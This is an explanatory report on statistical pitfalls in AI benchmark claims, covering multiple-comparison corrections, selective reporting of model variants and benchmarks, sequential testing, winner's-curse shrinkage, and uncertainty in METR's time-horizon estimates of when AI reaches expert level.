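A confidence interval for an overall rank describes performance averaged over many tasks. A user with one new task needs to know how far a model's rank on that task might be from its overall rank, so Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a prediction interval. More questions per task make a confidence interval narrower, but a prediction interval stays wide if the model is really better at some tasks than others.

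The procedure was demonstrated on TabArena, which compares 44 methods of making predictions from tables of data on 51 datasets, each counted as one task. Each method gets a rank interval on every dataset, which gives 51 lower ends and 51 upper ends. The method's prediction interval runs from the 13th-smallest lower end to the 13th-largest upper end, so a few unusual datasets cannot stretch it.

These settings guarantee only that the interval contains the true rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time, although coverage in simulations was usually much higher. Raising the guarantee to 95% with 51 datasets would require an interval from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end, which for many methods would include nearly every rank. The guarantee also assumes that the new dataset comes from the same population as the old ones, so a hospital whose records look nothing like TabArena's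 datasets can't rely on it.

The average ratings gave a misleading impression of KNN, a method that predicts from the most similar past cases. One version of KNN had a higher average rating than five other methods, but the prediction intervals placed every version at the bottom because all of them consistently ranked among the worst across datasets.

Two methods can also have the same prediction interval for different reasons. REALMLP and CAT, both near the top of TabArena, had identical intervals, but CAT's rank was uncertain on most individual datasets, while REALMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. REALMLP's rank was more precise on datasets where the task was to predict a number, and Neuhof and Benjamini expect it to do better than CAT on a new dataset of that kind.

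## Allowing for many models, benchmarks and looks

If enough AI models take a test, one of them may well appear to beat the experts even if none is better. Suppose 20 models are exactly as good as the experts, and a tester compares each model with a different group of experts on different questions. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead for the model. The chance that none does is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one model falsely appears to beat the experts is about 40%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

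On a real leaderboard, the models usually answer the same questions and are compared with the same human baseline, so their leads over the experts tend to rise and fall together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that any two leads over a shared baseline have a correlation of 1/2 if all the scores are equally uncertain and otherwise independent. With that correlation, the chance of at least one false lead among the 20 models falls to about 21%.

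However, false leads then tend to come in groups. The expected number is still 0.5 (20 × 0.025), so when there is at least one, the average is 2.4 (0.5/0.21), compared with 1.3 if the tests are independent. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) note the same effect in trials that compare several drugs with one control group (*Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*). If the experts in the baseline happen to be weaker than most, several models may outscore them, and the later results do little to confirm the first.

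### Three corrections

A correction can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the average share of findings that are false. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, show how high that share can be without a correction. If researchers test 100 useless treatments and five useful ones at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting each useful one, they will on average declare five useless treatments and four useful ones effective, so more than half of their findings are false.

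In the next example, six models each have a one-sided p-value for their lead over the experts, and the tester wants an error rate of 5%. A model passes if its p-value is at or below the cut-off, with one exception under Benjamini-Hochberg.

| Model | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
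| C | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Models that pass | A to E if uncorrected | A | A and B | A to D |

Bonferroni's method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 for the six tests here. The chance of at least one false finding is at most the sum of the separate chances, 6 × 0.0083, or 5%, however the tests are correlated.

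Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares each in turn with a cut-off of 5% divided by six, then five, then four, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Models A and B pass, but C fails because 0.026 is above 0.0125. This limits the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni does. Suppose that three of the six models are no better than the experts. When Holm's method reaches the first of these, at most three models have passed, so the cut-off is at most 5%/3. A false finding therefore requires the smallest of these three models' p-values to be below 5%/3, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

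The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, here to 5%. Each model's cut-off is 5% times its place in the list, divided by six. The last model in the list with a p-value within its cut-off is D, in fourth place, with a p-value of 0.030 and a cut-off of 0.0333. D and every model above it pass, including C, which missed its own cut-off. If none of the six models were better than the experts, we would expect about 6 × 0.030, or 0.18, of them to have p-values this small by chance. That is 4.5% of the four findings, within the 5% limit.

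Benjamini-Hochberg works when the tests are independent or positively correlated, as they are with a shared baseline. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which *Overview of frequent pattern mining* describes, handles other kinds of dependence. It divides each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/6 = 2.45, and only A passes the lower cut-offs.

A headline about a single model needs a limit on the family-wise error rate, because one false finding makes the whole claim wrong. Wason and Robertson likewise prefer to control this rate in trials that aim to pick one best treatment. A list of models at expert level can still be useful if it contains a few mistakes, so controlling the false discovery rate suits it better.

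Hospital statisticians use the false discovery rate for such lists. Solomon, Kasza and Moran (2014), in *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, compared death rates in 144 units. At the usual 5% level, about seven units would look unusual by chance even if all 144 were ordinary. Solomon and colleagues instead held the false discovery rate at 5%, so that on average no more than one in 20 of the units identified would be a mistake. They also identified seven units, all with high death rates.

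### The invented example with twenty models

The best of the 20 models led the experts by 6 points, with a standard error of 3.94 points before rounding, and passed the test for "not worse by more than 5 points". That test allowed a 5% chance of a false finding. Bonferroni's method allows each of the 20 models only 0.25%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.81. The lower end of the interval, previously −0.5, becomes

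6 − 2.81 × 3.94 = −5.1

and the claim narrowly fails.

Dunnett's test, another correction, accounts for the human baseline that all 20 models share. If the experts' error is the only error the comparisons share, the multiplier is about 2.70 and the lower end of the interval is −4.6, so the claim narrowly passes. Either correction is reasonable if the tester chose it beforehand, but with results this close, a tester who chooses afterwards can get either answer.

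### Variants that nobody publishes

Readers often don't know how many models to correct for, because a developer can test many versions and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for unreleased models on Arena and found that Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, while Google tested ten. Meta's count rises to 43 if variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard are included. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they never released.

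Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals around the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the intervals extend about 21 points each way and two identical models would therefore differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

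The two sides disagree much more about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

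If variants really differ in quality, testing many of them helps a developer find a better model, so part of the gain in score is real. The part due to luck fades as the published model collects new votes. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as LMArena has capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of Singh's co-authors work.

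New votes help correct a lucky score only on a leaderboard that keeps collecting data. On a fixed test such as GPQA Diamond, the lucky score remains, and the next section shows how to estimate the inflation. Luck can also make a significance test misleading, whether the inflation is large or small.

A reader who doesn't know how many variants a developer tried can still calculate the largest number for which the claim would remain statistically significant. With Bonferroni's method, this is 0.05 divided by the p-value, rounded down. In the invented example, the p-value for "not worse by more than 5 points" is 0.0026, and 0.05/0.0026 is about 19.2, so the claim would be significant if the developer had tried up to 19 variants, but it isn't because the developer tried 20.

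Yang and Chen developed a more precise version that allows for similarities between variants. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so they offer fewer chances of a lucky score than unrelated models do. 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are.

Yang and Chen applied this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks freely downloadable models. The top model's lead had a p-value of about 0.0045. It would remain significant if the developer had tried up to 11 variants by Bonferroni's method, or 13 to 17 after allowing for typical similarities between variants, but not if it had tried 27. Nobody knows how many the developer tried. Only three of the 394 leads between neighbouring models were significant even without a correction, so for most of the table the number of variants didn't matter.

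### Benchmarks chosen afterwards

A developer can also test one model on many benchmarks and announce only the best result. If a model equals the experts on each of eight independent benchmarks, it has an 18% chance of showing a statistically significant lead on at least one. With 20 such models and five benchmarks each, the chance of at least one false lead is 92%.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change which method looks best. It tested 13 methods of predicting future values, such as sales or electricity use, on 13 datasets. Most studies of such methods report about four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could make six of the 13 methods look like the best and put ten in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut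 the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

It is unclear how much AI developers select their benchmarks in this way. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can publish scores from the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the rest. But a missing score can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Several leading models already score above 90% on MMLU, so another high score would reveal little. Cost could also explain a missing score.

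*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for selective reporting by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks they don't. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 a year. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so chance could explain the difference. But the study used only 19 benchmarks. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so it could easily miss a developer that reports a benchmark for one model and omits it for the next.

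Naming the main benchmark before testing removes the problem for that benchmark. Otherwise, a developer should publish every result so that readers can correct for the total number of tests. That number can be large, as with the 527 tests on ForecastBench discussed later.

### Checking until a threshold is crossed

People watch leaderboards as new results arrive to see when an AI system passes the experts. The usual 95% interval is valid for a single check made at a time chosen in advance. Each further check adds to the probability that random error will produce a significant result, and someone who stops at the first significant result is likely to stop when random error favours the AI system.

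*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked their rank intervals 200 times along the way. The intervals should have had at most a 5% chance of any error. With one planned check, at least one interval was wrong in 3% to 4% of runs. With 200 checks, at least one was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used.

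A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every result, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. A tester can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

Khosravi and Huo build their test from an imaginary bet. To test whether model A is better than model B, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed share of it, say a quarter, on A at every question. If only A is right, the money grows by 25%. If only B is right, it shrinks by 25%, and otherwise it stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches 20, the tester can therefore declare A better with at most a 5% chance of error, no matter how often anyone looked at the results.

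The drawback is that the evidence has to be stronger. In the earlier paired example, only the model was right on 24 questions and only the expert on 12. That lead was significant in a single planned test, but the gambler would finish with 1.25²⁴ × 0.75¹², or 6.7 units, well short of the 20 needed. Because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. In this example, the five would average only 3.5 units.

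For ranks, Khosravi and Huo run such a bet for each model in a pair and list every possible order of the models, including ties. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835. If a proposed order is correct, all the bets that contradict it are fair or unfavourable, and so is their average, however the models' scores are correlated. The method rules out an order once that average reaches 20 units. Each model's rank interval comes from the remaining orders. In the simulation with 200 checks, this method made an error in 1.6% of runs. For large tables, a quicker version avoids listing every order but may separate fewer models.

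The method can also save money, because testers can stop testing a model as soon as they have reached a conclusion about it. On MMLU, settling which of 395 models belonged in the top three took only 6.2% of the answers a full test would have required. Closely matched models take longer. Among the 20 best models on a science test called ARC-Challenge, testers could not confirm any differences halfway through the test, but by the end they had confirmed 82% of them.

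These guarantees don't cover a leaderboard that adds models over time, because the tester has to fix the list of models at the start. The models also have to answer the same questions, so the method doesn't apply to Arena's votes. Someone waiting for a future model to pass the experts would still need to correct for each model added.

### The case against correcting

Some statisticians object to correcting for multiple tests at all. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014) describes the debate in medicine. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that scientists should never correct, because correction assumes that nothing works and hides real effects when something does. Others see no need to correct when one trial tests several unrelated drugs, since separate trials of those drugs would not have needed it. Molloy and colleagues add that a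 journal issue may report many trials, and nobody corrects for all of them together.

Correcting for many models can make a real lead much harder to detect. If a model's true lead over the experts is 10 points and the standard error is 3.94, as in the invented example, a single test at the 2.5% level has a 72% chance of detecting it. Bonferroni's correction for 20 models cuts the chance to 31%, so the tester would usually miss a real and important advance.

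As with rank intervals, whether to correct for testing many models depends on how the model in the claim was chosen. A hospital that chose its model before the test doesn't need to correct for the other 19, but a journalist who writes about whichever model scored highest does.

Variants of one model resemble doses of one drug. Molloy and colleagues argue that researchers must correct for the number of doses, even across separate trials, because success at any dose would let the manufacturer claim that the drug works. Similarly, a developer with 27 variants can claim success if any of them beats the experts. Wason and colleagues also cite the view that a correction matters more when one party stands to gain from the extra tests. In the larger, confirmatory trials they reviewed, researchers corrected more often when testing several doses (eight of 12 trials) than when testing separate treatments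 (six of 20).

A second test can avoid most of the loss. The tester uses the first test only to find the leading model, then compares that model with new experts on new questions. Only one model takes the second test, so the result needs no correction. If the standard error is the same, the second test again has a 72% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead. Metaculus similarly used separate questions to pick its bot team.

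## Shrinking the top model's score

When many models take a test, the leading model's score probably overstates its true ability, because the model that comes first is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A second test gives the leading model a fresh score, but most readers have only the first one.

In the invented example, luck alone could produce the leader's score. Suppose all 20 models would get 70% right in the long run, the same as the experts, and their errors are independent. Each score then has a standard error of 3.24 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is 70 + 1.87 × 3.24, or about 76%, which is what the leader scored.

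But the 20 models actually averaged 68%, and some may really be better than others. Shrinkage estimates how much of the spread in their scores is due to luck. The larger that share, the further it moves each score toward the average.

### How far to shrink

An observed score is a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to ability, the variances add up:

observed variance = true variance + sampling variance

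The models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the observed variance is 16. The usual formula gives the sampling variance as 0.68 × 0.32 / 200, which is 10.9 in squared percentage points. That leaves 5.1 for the true variance, so the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points. The ratio of true to observed variance is 5.1/16, or 0.32, and each model keeps that share of its distance from the average:

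shrunken score = average + ratio × (observed score − average)

For the leader, this is 68 + 0.32 × 8, or 70.6%.

The correction is this large because a true score of 76% would be 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Models that good are very rare in this pool, while models with a true score of 70% or 71% are common, and some of them will score higher by chance. Bayes' rule weights the average and the observed score by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The observed score's weight is 0.32, and the remaining uncertainty (the posterior standard deviation) is √(0.32 × 10.9), or about 1.9 points. Statisticians call the method empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates the starting assumption from the data.

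The experts scored 70% with a standard error of 2.5 points. After shrinkage, the model leads them by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of √(1.9² + 2.5²), or 3.1, so the probability that the model is truly better is about 0.57. Without shrinkage, the same calculation would give 0.94. The weaker claim, that the model is no more than 5 points worse than the experts, still has a probability of 0.96.

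These probabilities need no further correction for picking the best of 20, as long as the assumed distribution of true scores is right. As Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey explain in *Inference on Winners* (2023), someone who already has all the scores learns nothing new from being told which was highest.

The ratio of 0.32 is uncertain. If all 20 models were equally good, their scores would still vary this much about 8% of the time, and the top model's true score would be 68%, the same as the others'.

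The assumption of independent errors matters even more. The models answered the same questions, so they share part of their error, and the shared part does not add to the spread of their scores. Suppose differences in difficulty account for 0.10 of the variance of a single answer, as assumed earlier for the experts. The sampling variance that separates the models then falls to 5.9, the ratio rises to 0.63, and the top model's score shrinks only to 73.1%. If the experts found the same questions hard, the probability that the model is better rises to about 0.83. A tester with results for each question should therefore estimate the sampling variance from the differences between models.

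### Batters, schools and hospitals

In 1961, the statisticians James and Stein proved that when estimating three or more quantities at once, shrinking all the estimates toward a common point gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse.

The best-known demonstration of shrinkage is from 1975, when Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of about 3.5. But it lowered the leader's average too much. Roberto Clemente's .400 shrank to about .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

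League-table statisticians adopted the same method for schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter justify it by a default assumption that institutions are broadly similar after adjustment for their pupils or patients. The method moves excellent results a long way toward the average if the school is small, and less if it is large. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) shows shrunken estimates for 266 English schools, about half of them with intervals that included the overall average.

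### The probability of being best

An analyst can also estimate the probability of each rank by running Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation of ranks with each model's curve centred on its shrunken score instead of its observed one. A model's probability of being best is the share of draws in which it comes first.

For two models, the probability that one is better than the other is easy to calculate by hand. If the runner-up in the invented example scored 75%, its score shrinks to 70.2%, and the leader has only a 55% chance of being better. Even against a model with an average score of 68%, the leader's chance is 83%.

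Shrinkage preserves the models' order when they all answer the same number of questions, but it can change the order when they don't. For example, another model that scored 78% on only 50 questions would have a sampling variance of about 43.5. Its score would keep a tenth of its distance from the average and shrink to about 69%, below the leader's 70.6%.

Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, argue that even shrunken scores may be the wrong basis for choosing the best. To find the top tenth of a group, they propose ranking members by the probability that each is in the top tenth. This gives the same order as shrinkage when all scores are equally precise, but can differ when they are not.

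They also show that no method works well on very noisy data. Suppose true ability follows a bell curve and the measurement error is about as large as the differences in ability. Then a member selected for the top tenth may have only about an even chance of belonging there, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. The invented example is noisier, with a sampling error of 3.3 points and a true spread of 2.3.

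### Correcting the winner without a pool

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that makes no assumption about how true scores are distributed. A model comes first only if it beats the runner-up, so its score must come from the part of its bell curve above the runner-up's score. Their method finds the true score for which the observed score would be the median of that part of the curve. That estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true scores are.

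The table applies this to the invented example, with a standard error of 3.3 points and two possible scores for the runner-up. It assumes the 20 scores have the same average and spread in both cases.

| Runner-up's score | Leader's corrected score | 95% interval | Leader's shrunken score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69.2% | 36% to 81% | 70.6% | 67% to 74% |
| 72% | 75.4% | 65% to 82% | 70.6% | 67% to 74% |

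The two methods nearly agree when the top two scores are close, but differ by almost five points when the leader is well ahead. The method of Andrews and colleagues treats a clear lead over the runner-up as evidence that selection mattered little. Shrinkage depends on how unusual the leader's score is in the whole pool, not on its lead over the runner-up.

The interval that starts at 36% shows how imprecise an estimate can be without a pool. A score just above the runner-up's suggests that the true score is lower, but gives little information about how much lower. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method by default. Its intervals are never longer than a 99.5% simultaneous interval, which here would extend about 12 points in each direction.

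They tested their method on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Twelve sites showed little effect, but participants in San Jose earned over $6,500 more than the control group in two years. The government then tried the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

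Correcting for the winner's curse changed the estimate for San Jose, the best JOBSTART site, by at most $3, because no other site came close. In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, however, the usual estimate for the best site was too high by nearly $2,000.

Shrinkage would have left San Jose with only about a quarter of its lead over the average site, if all the sites were measured equally well. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the sites' true effects was only slightly more than half that of the observed effects. The share of the lead that remains is the ratio of the variances, which is the square of that figure, or a little over a quarter. San Jose also did well in a separate trial, which suggests that it really was exceptional and that shrinkage would have hidden this. The average of the pool was still a better guide to the 12 new sites.

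### Shrinkage in AI evaluation

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on 14 AI leaderboards. They estimate that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for first with 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard. The correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

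Xu and colleagues use a form of the bootstrap in which a computer repeatedly draws 268 of the 500 tasks, allowing repeats, and finds the winner on each draw. It then subtracts the winner's score on the full test from its score on that draw. The correction is the average difference, scaled down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. The bootstrap usually handles tied systems poorly, and drawing fewer tasks than the test contains reduces this problem. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. These resampling frequencies serve much the same purpose as the probability of being best.

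Simple shrinkage did poorly in a simulation modelled on this leaderboard. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average, and empirical Bayes removed only 22% of that excess, compared with 85% for the bootstrap. This is probably because the 173 systems differed so widely in ability that the ratio of true to observed variance was close to 1, which left every score almost unchanged. But many systems near the top were close together, so luck still played a large part in which one scored highest. Shrinking toward a smaller pool of similar systems might have worked better.

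The bootstrap can also overcorrect. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true scores were 10 points apart. The winner's score was almost unbiased, but the bootstrap still lowered it by about 0.18 points.

Using one part of the tasks to select the winner and the other to score it removed nearly all the bias in the simulation. The corrected scores were slightly less accurate than the bootstrap's, however, because they varied more. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated splits for a related problem. Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best result, which inflates the winning prompt's score even if they test only one model.

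Most other uses of these methods in AI evaluation pool questions or tasks instead of models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools results across questions, which makes the overall score more stable when a model has attempted some questions more often than others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pools five tasks in a trial of whether AI helps beginners more than the internet does. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two models and three tasks, one of which had very few questions. Because of that task, the bootstrap interval for the difference between the models included zero, although one model was really better. A hierarchical statistical model, which estimates all the tasks together, reduced the noise from that task.

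*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one hierarchical model to nine benchmarks. It separates the part of an AI model's performance that persists across benchmarks from the parts that depend on the tasks or on the software around the model. This works only if groups of models share some benchmarks or software. Without that overlap, the analysis can still compare the groups, but the result comes from its starting assumptions rather than from evidence.

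### When the new model is unlike the old ones

Shrinkage treats the top model as a random draw from the pool of models. This assumption fails for a new frontier model because its developer built it to be better than the older models, often with more computing power and new training methods. Pulling its score toward theirs can therefore hide a real advance.

Suppose a new model with a true score of 82% joins the 20 in the invented example and scores exactly 82%. With the ratio of 0.32, its shrunken score is 72.5%, which removes more than two thirds of its real lead over the average. Adding the new model to the pool and recalculating the ratio raises the estimate to about 76%, because one very high score increases the observed variance, but this is still six points too low. Shrinkage also made the estimate of Clemente's batting average too low, though to a lesser degree.

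Predictors can partly solve this problem. Goldstein's school model uses pupils' earlier test scores and social background to shrink each school's result toward the one expected for a school with its intake. An analyst could similarly predict each AI model's score from its release date and shrink the score toward that prediction. The ratio would then use only the true variance that the release date doesn't explain.

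In the invented example, suppose the release date explains half of the true variance and predicts a score of 71% for the leader. The remaining true variance is 2.6, the ratio falls to 0.19, and the leader's score shrinks to 71 + 0.19 × 5, or about 72%. Assuming the prediction line is exact, the probability that the model is better than the experts rises from 0.57 to 0.75. This change comes entirely from deciding what to compare the model with, so a tester should choose the predictors before seeing the result.

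Release dates capture steady progress but not a sudden jump. With the same prediction of 71%, the new model's score of 82% would shrink to 73.1%, hardly better than before. Results on other benchmarks are more useful for detecting a jump. If the new model is far ahead on those too, the prediction from them might be 80%, and its score would shrink only to 80.4%.

Even with good predictors, shrinkage doesn't guarantee correct intervals. Andrews and colleagues examined estimates of how well children from different American neighbourhoods do as adults. Researchers had already shrunk these estimates toward predictions based on each neighbourhood's characteristics. In simulations of 50 regions, the resulting 95% intervals for the top neighbourhoods contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region. On average, the intervals missed the true value more often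 in regions where the true values were further from a bell curve.

An analyst can estimate the shape of the distribution from the scores instead of assuming a bell curve. Gu and Koenker describe Tweedie's formula, which multiplies the sampling variance by the rate at which the curve of observed scores falls at the model's score, divided by the curve's height there. For the leader in the original example, a bell curve falls by half its height per point, so the correction is 10.9 × 0.5, or 5.4 points, the same as before. If very good models were more common and the curve fell by only a fifth of its height per point, the correction would be 2.2 points. The leader's correction depends on the slope at the top of the range, and twenty models are far too few to measure it there.

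The objection therefore still holds for a model that leads on only one benchmark. The model may have a real new skill, it may have been lucky, or its training may have included the test questions. Shrinkage treats most of such a lead as luck, while the method of Andrews and colleagues would barely reduce a large lead. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind can show how much was luck, and it also makes the choice of pool less important. If the model with a true score of 82% answered 2,000 questions instead of 200, its sampling variance would fall to about 1.1 and the ratio would rise to 0.82. Even with the old pool's average of 68%, its score would shrink only to about 79.5%.

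## Dating the moment when expert level is reached

Analysts often estimate when AI will match human experts by extrapolating the trend in AI scores. The estimated date can be uncertain by a year or more even when scores are clearly rising.

### From a gap to a date

If AI systems trail the experts by a gap g and close v of it each year, they will catch up in g/v years. Dividing the error in the gap by the speed gives the error in the date:

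error in the date = error in the gap / speed of progress

ForecastBench, the test behind the July 2026 parity claim, uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.02 would take 1.25 years to close. If we assume the gap has a standard error of 0.005, the date would have a standard error of 0.005/0.016, or 0.31 years, and a 95% interval of about seven months either way.

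The speed is also an estimate, and its error matters more the further off the crossing is. If the two errors are independent and T is the time to the crossing, then approximately

standard error of the date = √( SE(gap)² + T² × SE(speed)² ) / speed

With an assumed standard error of 0.003 for the speed, the interval grows to nine months either way. It should also be longer on the late side, because a speed of 0.010 instead of 0.016 would delay the crossing by nine months, while a speed of 0.022 would bring it forward by only four.

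When scores rise faster, an error in a score shifts the estimated date less. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between March 2025 and March 2026, so an error of two points shifts the estimated date by only about seven weeks.

The first model to score above the experts tends to appear before models' true ability reaches expert level, because each new model is another chance for a lucky score.

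### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI progress comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR. It tracks the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and that AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Many people mistake the horizon for the time an AI system can work unaided.

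METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program grades the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

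For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

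The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each resample. Resampling whole families accounts for correlation between results on related tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower end is 1.4 doublings below the estimate, and the upper end is 2.1 doublings above it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's recent doubling time as 129 days. At that rate, Opus 4.5 could have been six months behind its estimated level or nine months ahead of it.

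The next model's interval was even wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's fitted curve was shallow, with a β of about 0.6, judging from its 80% time horizon of roughly 70 minutes. On this curve, the model succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. If its measured success rate on 12-hour tasks were 10 percentage points too high, its estimated time horizon would be twice the true value.

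### The audit of March 2026

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on choices in the analysis. The table shows the effects on the 50% time horizons of recent models.

| Source of error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way (included in the interval) |
| Shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves give up to 35% less |
| Noise in human times | Correcting for it might give 30% less, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
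| Public tasks | Leaving them out gives 40% less for Opus 4.6, and little change for most models |
| Modelling error, now corrected | The correction gave up to 20% less |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. The roughly 230 tasks range from one second to over 20 hours of work, and none takes more than 30 hours. Repeated attempts at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that models succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

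The modelling error was a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. According to Metavert, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

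The human times are very noisy. In 80% of cases, a single person's time is within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and an expert's estimate is within a factor of four. Averaging four people's times would reduce the factor of three to about 1.7. But few people attempt the longest tasks. In the discussion below *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that about five of the longest 30 tasks have measured times. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, for the same reason that the top model's score is.

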